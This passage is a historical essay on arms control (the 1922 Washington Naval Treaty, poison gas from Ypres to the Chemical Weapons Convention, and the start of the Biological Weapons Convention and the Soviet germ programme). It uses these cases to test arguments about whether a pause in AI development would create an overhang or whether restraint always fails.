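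Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921. He proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and listed the ships that each country should scrap. Five powers signed a treaty the following February. Its stated aim, in the preamble printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), was "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". Article III of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) required them to abandon their capital-ship building programmes, apart from permitted replacements. These were the eventual ceilings on total tonnage.

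| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties could not start replacements for ten years, except that Britain could start two immediately, and France and Italy could start a few from 1927. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides from a publisher of naval wargames, puts the total to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons.

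Huntington warned that states like to give up ships they were never going to build, but these cuts included ships already under construction. The United States stopped work on the USS Washington, a battleship about three-quarters complete, and used her as a target until she sank. It also abandoned six other battleships on the slipways. Congress had grown reluctant to pay for the whole programme, so some of those ships might have been cancelled anyway, but the admirals of all five navies still regarded the battleship as the weapon that decided wars at sea.

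Each country gained something. The United States obtained parity with Britain and a 10:6 margin over Japan, and it ended a race that Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, calls "financially unsustainable". Britain avoided a contest it could not afford. Japan had asked for 10:7, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for less. Japan accepted 10:6 in return for a freeze on new American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

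Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought Japan had done well from the treaty because he doubted it could win a building race against American industry. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him calling the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties". It also reports that France asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships and accepted half of that after winning concessions on cruisers and submarines.

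The treaty had no inspectors, but each party had to tell the others when it authorised, began and finished a replacement ship, and what the ship's dimensions were. That was enough to police the number of battleships, though it would not have worked for bombers, because a battleship took several years to build in one of a handful of shipyards, where foreign attachés could easily see it.

### Cheating, substitution and Japan's exit

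The United States, Britain and Japan started no battleships between January 1923 and the end of 1936. When the first building holiday was about to expire, they extended it. In Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, the parties gave up their right to lay down replacements from 1931 to 1936. France and Italy did not accept all of the London treaty, and they began a few new ships in the 1930s, as the Washington terms allowed.

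Some governments worked around the treaty's limit on ship weight, and others broke it. The treaty measured a ship's weight without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, so British designers worked out how to use water as part of a ship's protection. The Americans spent money on lighter machinery and better steel, which was legal. Italy and Japan understated the weight of some ships. The Italian battleship Littorio, officially 35,000 tons, displaced more than 40,000. These violations made ships perhaps a sixth heavier than the treaty allowed, but did not produce any secret battleships.

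A bigger problem was that navies could build cruisers in place of battleships. The Washington Treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns and did not limit their number. All five navies started building cruisers of almost exactly that size, including the Americans, who might otherwise have preferred something different. Eight years later, the London treaty dealt with much of the problem by capping cruiser numbers for Britain, Japan and the United States.

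Japan left because many of its officers had always thought the ratio humiliating and dangerous, and the London treaty made them angrier. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had accepted the treaty, and Hamaguchi died the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington Treaty required, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936. Britain laid down two battleships the next morning, and Japan began the Yamato in November 1937. At about 64,000 tons and with 18-inch guns, the Yamato far exceeded the old limits, and Japan hid its true size from the Americans until well into the war.

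The treaty therefore meets the conditions for a good counterexample to the claim that restraint always fails. It limited the building of battleships, an earlier stage than their use. It held for fourteen years among states that could still have built battleships, thought them valuable and feared each other. But it depended on Japan's consent and could not last once Japan preferred an open race.

### Carriers

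The treaty limited aircraft carriers too, but it also helped their development by letting each country turn two capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States made the Lexington and the Saratoga from battlecruisers it would otherwise have scrapped, and Japan made the Akagi and the Kaga the same way. These large ships could carry far more aircraft than the small experimental carriers of the time, and their crews spent the next decade learning how to use them.

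Aircraft improved quickly while battleships changed little. Early carriers flew wood-and-fabric biplanes, but by 1941 the best carried metal monoplanes that could strike a fleet 200 miles away, while a battleship's guns reached about 20 miles. In November 1940, 21 old British biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto. Aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor a year later, and at Midway in June 1942 the opposing fleets never came within sight of each other.

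Later accounts sometimes exaggerate the carrier's advantage over the battleship. German battleships sank the British carrier Glorious with gunfire in 1940, and Japanese battleships caught a group of small American carriers off Samar in 1944. Carrier aircraft alone sank only two battleships on the open sea, the Yamato and her sister Musashi, and each sinking took hundreds of aircraft. A sensible admiral in 1942 still wanted both kinds of ship, but he wanted carriers first, and shipyards could finish them sooner.

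### Did the treaty store up a burst of building?

Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that it would create an overhang, meaning held-back progress that would arrive all at once when the pause ended. In an online debate, one commenter gave the Washington Treaty as an example. He said that battleship building stopped, but that after the treaty collapsed, the United States built ten new battleships and 141 carriers during the war. By one dataset, the US navy grew from about 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

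He also weighted carriers by fighting value, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a fleet carrier. The 141 consisted of 27 fleet carriers and 114 escort carriers, equivalent to 61.2 fleet carriers, more than eight times the prewar figure of 7.3. He thought that this growth had surprised Japan, and that Japan would never have attacked if the Americans had been building steadily all along.

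His opponent had looked at the same tonnage data, which seemed to show a burst for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers that had been bound by the same treaty. He then consulted a naval historian and decided not to trust the figures, because they mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The historian, who joined the debate, said that any war with Japan would have made the United States build many ships, and that with neither the treaties nor the war, it would not have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945.

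The dates when countries laid ships down are better evidence. If the treaty had been preventing a lot of building, construction should have jumped in 1937, after it expired. The United States laid down one battleship that year and one the next. It took until 1941 to start all ten of its new battleships and until 1944 to finish them, and they were fewer than the sixteen capital ships that Congress had authorised in 1916 alone. In the three and a half years between the end of the treaty and the fall of France in June 1940, the United States began one carrier, the Hornet. Congress voted for 18 more the following month.

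For most of the period, Congress's reluctance to pay for more carriers, rather than the ceiling on them, held the Americans back. In early 1934, American carriers in service and under construction came to about 80,000 tons, out of a permitted 135,000.

Britain fits the argument better. It laid down five battleships and four fleet carriers in 1937, and at least the battleships were partly a backlog, since most of its existing ones were more than twenty years old. But by then Britain was rearming in every way it could. Its aircraft production, which no treaty limited, rose from about 1,900 in 1936 to about 7,900 in 1939. American aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1939 to 96,000 in 1944, a steeper rise than in carriers. Since production of weapons that no treaty had limited grew as fast as production of those that had been limited, the war is the natural explanation for the growth.

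Japan also knew about the American programme in advance, because Congress debated it in public. Japanese planners knew that their navy would fall too far behind to catch up once the ships entered service, which was one of their reasons for attacking in 1941.

The commenter had a sound point about aircraft. A limit on ships did not slow progress in engines, airframes or bombs, so a carrier built in 1942 was a much better weapon than one built in 1922. Progress outside a limit can make the limited thing more dangerous when the limit ends. He also granted that a pause with an overhang still leaves total progress behind where it would have been without the pause, so "pauses don't work" is an incomplete summary of his argument.

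### The battleship retires

Britain finished its last battleship, HMS Vanguard, in 1946 and scrapped her in 1960. The United States cancelled the five battleships it had planned to follow the Iowa class. It kept the four Iowas in reserve and brought some of them back to bombard shores in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. In the Gulf they used cruise missiles as well as guns. The last one in service, the USS Missouri, retired in March 1992.

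No treaty required navies to retire their battleships. Aircraft and then missiles did the battleship's main job from farther away, and navies had little reason to pay more than a thousand sailors to crew a gun platform. Like the wooden warship, the battleship was replaced by something better, so its retirement is equally weak evidence that states will give up a weapon with no better replacement.

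But the name came back in December 2025, when President Trump announced a new class of American battleships, to begin with a USS Defiant. Breaking Defense (2026) gives the planned weight as roughly 35,000 tons, about three and a half times that of an Arleigh Burke destroyer. The Washington Treaty set the same limit for a single capital ship, though navies then weighed ships without fuel. The new battleship is a missile ship, whereas the old ones relied on heavy guns and thick armour to fight each other. El Español's *El Senado de EEUU frena el acorazado de Trump* (2026) lists the difficulty of fitting hypersonic missiles among the doubts about the new ship.

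Knowledge of how to design large warships has survived better than the capacity to build them. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) estimates that 15 of the planned nuclear-powered battleships would cost about $275 billion through 2056, including about $23 billion for the first. Outlook India's *Trump-Class Battleships* (2026) reports the office's finding that the plan would push shipbuilding costs 18 per cent above the navy's estimates. The office also warns that by 2035 the navy's plans would more than double the tonnage of large surface warships that American yards must build, which could be difficult for them.

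Congress has shown little enthusiasm for the plan. In July 2026 the defence news site TWZ described a provision in a House bill that would restrict the navy's freedom to sign contracts for the ship. The White House objected to the provision. El Español reports that on 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed cutting about $1.84 billion for the battleship from the 2027 budget, and called the money for advance purchases "early to need". The White House has asked for an exemption for the ship in the next stopgap spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, and Congress faces a deadline of 11 December.

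## Poison gas: used on a large scale, then held back

Navies gave up the battleship because they had something better, but that explanation fits poison gas less well. Armies used gas on a large scale from 1915 to 1918 and made even more of it for the next world war, but the main European enemies did not use it on each other's armies. Between 1997 and 2023, governments destroyed all the gas they had declared.

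### The declaration of 1899 and the attack at Ypres

The 1899 Hague conference that banned bombing from balloons also banned gas shells. In *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC), the parties agreed to give up "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This ban had no expiry date, but like the balloon ban it applied only to wars between parties and lapsed if a non-party joined the war. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused to sign. He said that nobody yet knew whether such shells would be decisive, and that he did not see why choking men with gas was worse than drowning them by torpedoing their ship at night. Britain did not join until August 1907 (FCDO 1907). When war began in 1914, Germany, France and Britain were all parties.

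France used rifle grenades filled with tear gas from August 1914, and Germany fired irritant shells at the British in October and at the Russians in January 1915. *Gas Warfare* (Faith, 2016) describes all of these as ineffective. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a six-kilometre front and let the wind carry the gas. Since a cylinder is not a projectile, Germany could claim to have complied with the declaration. A separate Hague rule against "poison or poisoned weapons" was harder to evade.

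*One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) reports that the cloud killed at least 1,000 people and injured 4,000. The Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners but had no reserves ready to advance further, because their commander had mainly wanted a diversion while he moved troops east. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria had worried beforehand that the Allies would copy the weapon and that the wind there usually blew towards the Germans.

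The British cabinet took several meetings to approve retaliating with gas. On 25 September, five months after Ypres, British troops released chlorine at Loos. The air was almost still, and over three days their own gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven. British scientists had already been working on tear gas, so Britain might have used some kind of gas anyway, but it adopted chlorine because Germany had, which makes this a very clear case of rivalry forcing a weapon into use.

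### What gas did, and what masks did to gas

The armies used more gas every year.

| Year | Gas used in battle (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1915 | 3,870 |
| 1916 | 16,535 |
| 1917 | 38,635 |
| 1918 | 65,160 |
| Total | 124,200 |

They also used about two million tons of high explosive. By the end of the war, gas shells made up about half of the artillery ammunition Germany fired and a quarter of Britain's.

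The usual estimate is 1.3 million gas casualties, including about 91,000 deaths, though *Trauma-toxicology* gives 1.3 million as the number who survived. Both figures are uncertain. Faith lists 496,000 casualties for France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the countries with dependable data, so most of the casualty total comes from rougher estimates for other countries. Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* counts 56,000 of the dead as Russian, a number that historians dispute.

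Gas injured far more people than it killed. About 4% of British gas casualties and about 2% of American ones died, compared with roughly a quarter of Americans hit by other weapons. After the war, some officers and scientists concluded that gas was more humane than other weapons.

The death rate was low partly because protection improved quickly. In May 1915 British soldiers received cotton pads soaked in chemicals that neutralised chlorine. In June the army issued 2.5 million treated flannel hoods, and it had a better hood ready when Germany first used phosgene, a deadlier gas, against British troops that December. By January 1917 every British soldier had a box respirator, which drew air through a canister of charcoal and chemical granules. Armies also drilled their men to put masks on fast, and a trained soldier with a few seconds' warning would usually live.

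Attackers then tried to gas men before they could put on their masks, or to get around the mask. The British built the Livens projector, a simple mortar that they could fire by the thousand at once, so that a dense cloud arrived before anyone had a mask on. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917. It burned skin as well as lungs and stayed on the ground for days, which made a mask much less useful. The Russian government was slow to supply decent masks, so Russia's losses show what gas did to unprotected troops. A Russian chemist who oversaw the response wrote that the first big cylinder attack poisoned seven or eight thousand men in one night and that most of them died.

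Gas did not break the deadlock in the trenches. Masks made it harder for soldiers to see, hear and breathe, so gas could still slow gun crews, but both sides could use it this way. Brigadier James Edmonds, the British official historian, later wrote that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose." Charles Foulkes, who had commanded Britain's gas troops, thought it might have been decisive in 1919. He was defending his life's work, but every army had planned to fire more gas that year, so the generals thought it was worth having.

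### The Geneva Protocol

After the war most governments wanted to outlaw gas, though their military advisers doubted that they could. In 1920 officers advising the League of Nations reported that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question, and that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in wartime. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could stop the use of gas without stopping its manufacture, and that its ingredients made this harder than stopping the manufacture of guns. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) treats this as an early encounter with the dual-use problem, since many of the poisons also had commercial uses. At the Washington conference five powers agreed to ban gas warfare, but the treaty never took effect because France disliked its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

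The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 banned the use of gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". It did not limit research, production or stocks, and it had no inspectors. It came into force in 1928, and 146 states are now parties.

Zanders explains that the protocol works like a contract. The parties promised only each other not to use gas, so if one used it, its victim could reply with gas. The promise did not cover states that had not joined, colonies or insurgents. Many governments spelled this out when they joined, in reservations that kept their right to retaliate. In effect, as NTI puts it, the protocol was a "no-first-use agreement". A government that wanted to be able to retaliate needed gas of its own, so the protocol gave governments no reason to stop producing it.

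The United States signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, and Japan did not ratify it until 1970. Two of the states with the largest chemical industries were therefore not bound by it during the Second World War.

### Ethiopia, China and the unused stocks

Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol when Italy invaded in October 1935. From December, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed several hundred tons of mustard gas on troops, villages and livestock. Many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot, and hardly any had masks. Italy first denied using gas and then called it a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations imposed sanctions that excluded oil, and lifted them in July 1936.

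Japan used gas in China from 1937, on around 2,000 occasions by Chinese counts. China had little protection against gas and could not retaliate with it. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued, the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure". Japan used gas less after that, and its high command ordered its forces to stop using it in 1944.

Meanwhile the great powers were making far more gas than anyone had fired in the previous war. Rough estimates of production are 135,000 tons for the United States, 70,000 for Germany, 40,000 for Britain and 8,000 for Japan. The Soviet figure is uncertain but may have exceeded 100,000. Germany's total included about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent with no Allied equivalent, which a German chemist had discovered in 1936 while looking for insecticides.

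They also carried their stocks close to the front. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in Bari, Italy, that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen and killed more than 80, as well as an unknown number of Italian civilians. The United States had sent the bombs in case Germany used gas first. Apart from accidents like this and a few small or disputed incidents, the main European enemies fought for nearly six years without using gas against each other's forces.

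### Why did they hold back?

Fear of retaliation explains a good deal. It predicts that states will use gas on enemies who cannot reply in kind and spare those who can, as Italy and Japan did. It also fits Germany's behaviour in 1943, when Hitler asked about using nerve gas and the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make it too, and in larger quantities. Ambros was wrong, but by then Allied bombers could reach most German cities. His mistake probably helped to keep nerve gas out of the war, unlike the missile gap, where a mistaken belief about a rival sped up an arms build-up.

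Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for American restraint against Japan in 1945. Germany had surrendered, and Japan had almost no means of attacking American cities. Gas would have been useful against soldiers dug into caves, and in May General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested trying it. He thought it no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. The United States still didn't use it. This is only partial evidence that the restraint had other causes, because Japan could have retaliated against Chinese civilians and the war ended before the planned invasion.

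Another explanation is that gas was not worth using. It needed the right weather, it slowed an attacker's own troops, and masks stopped much of it. This is plausible for fast-moving armies with good equipment, such as Germany's in 1940, but less plausible for the Normandy landings. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground troops there, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach might have cost them their foothold. British officials also thought gas could be useful against a landing, since in 1940 they planned to spray it on German invaders on Britain's own beaches.

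Low military value and fear of retaliation are hard to separate as reasons for not using gas, because enemies who cannot retaliate with gas usually lack good masks too, so gas works best against them. Germany in 1944 is one of the few cases where the two can be separated. It held back its nerve agent even though the weapon would have been useful against the Allies, who did not expect it and could not detect or treat it. Germany had good reason to fear retaliation, because the Allies could have covered its cities in mustard gas.

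Armies may also have held back gas because they were not ready to use it. Legro stresses that most armies disliked gas and had not built their plans around it. This explanation fits 1939 and 1940 well, when Britain had little gas and Germany had less than its enemies supposed. But if unreadiness had been the main obstacle, we would expect someone to have used gas once the factories caught up. By 1944 the Allies had enormous stocks and trained units, and they still did not use gas.

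The remaining explanation is moral stigma, which the political scientist Richard Price has studied as a taboo. Roosevelt called gas inhumane and promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use it first. His dislike of it seems to have mattered, particularly in the Pacific. But stigma cannot explain why Germany held back on the battlefield while it was murdering millions of people with gas in extermination camps. Stigma also did not stop Churchill from asking his military chiefs in July 1944 to study a gas attack on Germany. He told them it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". The chiefs advised against an attack because they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate, and Churchill gave way.

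### Iraq against Iran and the Kurds

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and used mustard gas from 1983 and tabun from 1984. Tabun is a nerve agent, and this was apparently the first use of one in battle. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol about fifty years earlier. Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 600 tons of the nerve agent sarin and 140 tons of tabun. Iran estimates that around 100,000 people were exposed. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, which Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken, and killed 3,000 to 5,000 people, mostly civilians.

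Iraq's record is consistent with the idea that fear of retaliation restrains states. It used gas against Iran, which had none when the attacks began, and against the Kurds, who also had none. There is little good evidence that Iran ever used gas. In 1991 Iraq faced an American-led coalition with good masks and nuclear weapons, and it left its remaining gas unused.

Iraq's war with Iran is evidence against the idea that gas has little military value. Iraq used gas for five years, in growing quantities, and combined it with artillery and armour when it retook the Faw peninsula in April 1988. Iranian masks were scarce and often fitted poorly. The war also shows that an unprepared state can acquire gas if it wants it badly enough. Iraq had hardly any in 1980 and built an industry during the war, partly with equipment and chemicals from Western companies.

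The main evidence of stigma is that Iraq denied using gas until 1988. The stigma had little effect on other governments. The Security Council named Iraq as a user in 1986 but imposed no sanctions. The protocol did little to help the victims, but it gave the United Nations a legal basis for investigating. Zanders traces the Secretary-General's standing mechanism for such inquiries, set up in 1987, to this war.

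### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. It now has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons, so they may not use gas even in reply to a gas attack. They must also destroy any chemical weapons they have.

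The convention also closes the loophole that Germany used at Ypres. The 1899 declaration covered a particular kind of shell, while the convention covers all toxic chemicals except those held for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine legally, but loading it into a bomb makes it a chemical weapon. The convention also allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare.

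Members declare their stocks, weapons factories and relevant chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes its powers. Inspectors make routine visits to check the declarations, and they watch the destruction of weapons. They can also investigate alleged attacks. A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The suspected member has no right to refuse, though it can shield unrelated secrets. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments fear a false alarm or a challenge in return.

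Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia had the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in September 2017. The United States had nearly 28,000 tonnes and destroyed its last sarin rocket in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than a decade after the final deadline. Inspectors monitored each step. Both countries kept destroying their stocks as relations between them worsened, and the United States finished during the war in Ukraine.

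### Syria: a declaration with gaps

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by the American estimate. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange a deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

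Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons, and it kept using them. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* recounts that by January 2026 OPCW investigators had issued five reports naming those responsible for seven attacks in Syria. The investigators blamed government forces for attacks with sarin and chlorine, and Islamic State for mustard gas. In 2021 the OPCW's members took away Syria's vote, the first time they had done this to any country. Russia still disputes the findings against the former government.

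Inspectors could search much more freely after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The next month, Syria's new government admitted that its predecessor had hidden a production facility and two storage sites, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria regained its rights at the OPCW in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, though the bombs were empty. In September, 19 of the 26 problems with Syria's original declaration remained open. In early November a team found what is probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the OPCW's director-general said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

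The inspectors were most effective with what Syria chose to show them. They noticed early that its declaration was inconsistent, but could not find the hidden weapons until the government fell. The deal still removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war.

### Ukraine: tear gas in the trenches

The OPCW has confirmed three times that samples from the front in Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas. The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples* (2025) reports that the third confirmation, in June 2025, covered grenades, soil, vegetation and the remains of a drone, and that the OPCW did not blame either side.

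On 17 November 2026 the OPCW circulated the results of an investigation into an attack on 20 September 2024 near Illinka, in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukraine had carried out the investigation with the OPCW's help. Investigators matched samples to a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping a CS grenade on Ukrainian troops. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) calls the inquiry the first to connect the gas to the Russian military. Ukraine also says that a Russian state factory mass-produces the grenades and that a military arsenal sends them to the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

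The OPCW confirmed the chemical and helped with the method, but Ukraine made the finding about who dropped the grenade. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 similar attacks since 2022, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. Outsiders have not checked most of these. Western intelligence services say Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians out of trenches and then shoot them. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* reports that on 25 November, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop.

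Russia has also been accused of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War (FDD, 2024). But nobody has shown that it has used mustard gas or nerve agents on a large scale, even though it once had the world's largest declared stock of chemical weapons. If Ukraine's account is right, the ban is failing for the mildest chemicals it covers but has mostly held for the deadliest.

### Gas and the three claims

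The history of gas in the two world wars supports the claim that rivalry forces states to field a weapon. Britain adopted chlorine within five months of Ypres, and in the Second World War fear of the other side's gas led every major power to stockpile its own. The period after 1997 does not support the claim, because the United States and Russia gave up a weapon that either could have made again.

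The claim that restraint fails fits this history less well. Restraint did fail after the 1899 Hague declaration, and in Ethiopia, China and Iran. But in Europe between 1939 and 1945, enemies who hated each other, had huge stocks of gas and expected it to be useful in some battles still did not use it against each other. They held back only at the stage of use, largely because each side could retaliate, so this restraint protected strong countries and did almost nothing for anyone else. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans development and production, and most of its members have complied without needing gas of their own as a deterrent.

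Gas is also evidence against the claim that the world cannot get rid of a weapon once someone has built it, because states have destroyed all the stocks they declared. The counterexample is imperfect. Nuclear weapons had taken over deterrence, and accurate explosives could do much of what gas did on the battlefield, so the United States and Russia lost less by giving up gas than they would have in 1944. People also still know how to make it, and Syria showed that a government can keep some of its weapons by lying about them.

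## Biological weapons: renounced in public, developed in secret

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of germs as well as gas, although armies had hardly tried germ warfare. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union read the protocol as a promise not to strike first, and went on developing germ weapons. In 1972 governments agreed by treaty not to have such weapons at all. By then the United States had given up its own unilaterally. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

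### Japan, and the fear of Germany

Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, reportedly took the Geneva ban as a sign that germ weapons must be worth having. From 1936 he ran Unit 731, near Harbin in occupied Manchuria, where his staff killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Japanese forces also spread disease in Chinese towns and villages, mainly between 1940 and 1942. Estimates of the dead range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, because the same diseases also occurred naturally and wartime records are poor. In one 1942 campaign, Japanese troops caught the diseases too, and more than 1,700 reportedly died.

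China could not retaliate with biological weapons, just as it could not answer gas with gas. After the war the United States shielded Ishii and his colleagues from prosecution in exchange for their results. A Soviet court tried twelve other Japanese in 1949, and Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda.

The United States opened its own research centre at Camp Detrick, Maryland, in 1943, because officials feared that Germany and Japan were ahead. They were right about Japan, but Hitler had forbidden work on offensive germ weapons, and Allied investigators found little sign of it in Germany after the war. So the Americans were racing a German programme that hardly existed, as they were with the atomic bomb in the same years. Nearly 4,000 people worked on the American germ programme at its wartime peak, but the United States never used the results.

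After 1945 the United States had a new rival, the Soviet Union. In 1946 two of President Truman's aides, Clark Clifford and George Elsey, wrote that the country "must be prepared to wage atomic and biological warfare if necessary." In 1956 a new policy allowed the president to order the use of biological weapons first, rather than only in retaliation.

### Why Nixon gave them up

The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort when President Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The military had run large trials in the Pacific during the 1960s. But the public had turned against such weapons, especially after a nerve gas test in Utah in March 1968 apparently killed thousands of sheep. Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary, asked for a review, and Nixon ordered one in May 1969.

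On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate." In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted the factories, but kept working on defences.

The officials who reviewed the programme doubted that germs were much use on a battlefield. Germs act slowly, and their effects depend heavily on luck and weather, so a commander could not rely on them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs on Americans, he would respond with nuclear weapons.

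The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the government on arms control, also argued that American research was showing poorer states how to make a cheap weapon that might kill as many people as a nuclear one. A country that could afford a huge nuclear arsenal had good reason to keep mass killing expensive. This motive for restraint is selfish, and probably more reliable than disgust. It applies only to a country that is ahead in some other weapon, and only if other countries would learn from its research.

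This is a fairly good counterexample to the claim that rivalry forces weapons into use. The United States had an active rival and a working weapon, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep it. It is also the closest case so far to a state destroying its stocks with nothing better to replace them. But Nixon kept nuclear weapons, which could do the main job, so he was giving up only a second means of mass killing.

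### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had quietly ended its own programme in the late 1950s. In July 1969 it proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, governments had always negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection.

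The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Members may not pass any of this to others, and had to destroy existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

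The exemption exists because a country cannot make vaccines or test protective equipment without handling dangerous germs. The Chemical Weapons Convention later used much the same wording, so the exemption is not unusually lax, but that treaty has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not.

Under the biological treaty, a member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia made the first such complaint, in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had American support. Only China voted with it for an investigation. Since 1987 members have also agreed to report each year on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, but nobody verifies the reports. Wasil and colleagues counted 187 members in 2024 and three full-time staff to support them, compared with about 500 staff at the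 OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty.

### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet programme began in 1928. In February 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, announced that his country kept to the Geneva Protocol but was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an enemy who used them first. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, reports that other Soviet leaders thought the announcement a gross indiscretion. They preferred to say that only capitalist states had such weapons.

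At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing ceremony, the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that it had about 40,000 employees, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. The Defence Ministry had roughly 15,000 more, and the Agriculture Ministry had about 10,000 scientists working on weapons against crops and livestock. The total was about 65,000 people, some sixteen times the American wartime peak. Wasil and colleagues put Biopreparat's staff alone at over 50,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites, including at least seven factories that could begin production if a major war seemed likely.

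Most of these people did not officially know what they were working on. About 15% of Biopreparat's work was civilian, which gave it a cover story. Employees with more access were told that the work was defensive, and only a small group was told that it was offensive. At one institute, that group was 30 of 4,200 staff. One senior scientist later said that only a child could have failed to guess. *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the convention had come into force but did not print the articles that said what it banned.

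### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

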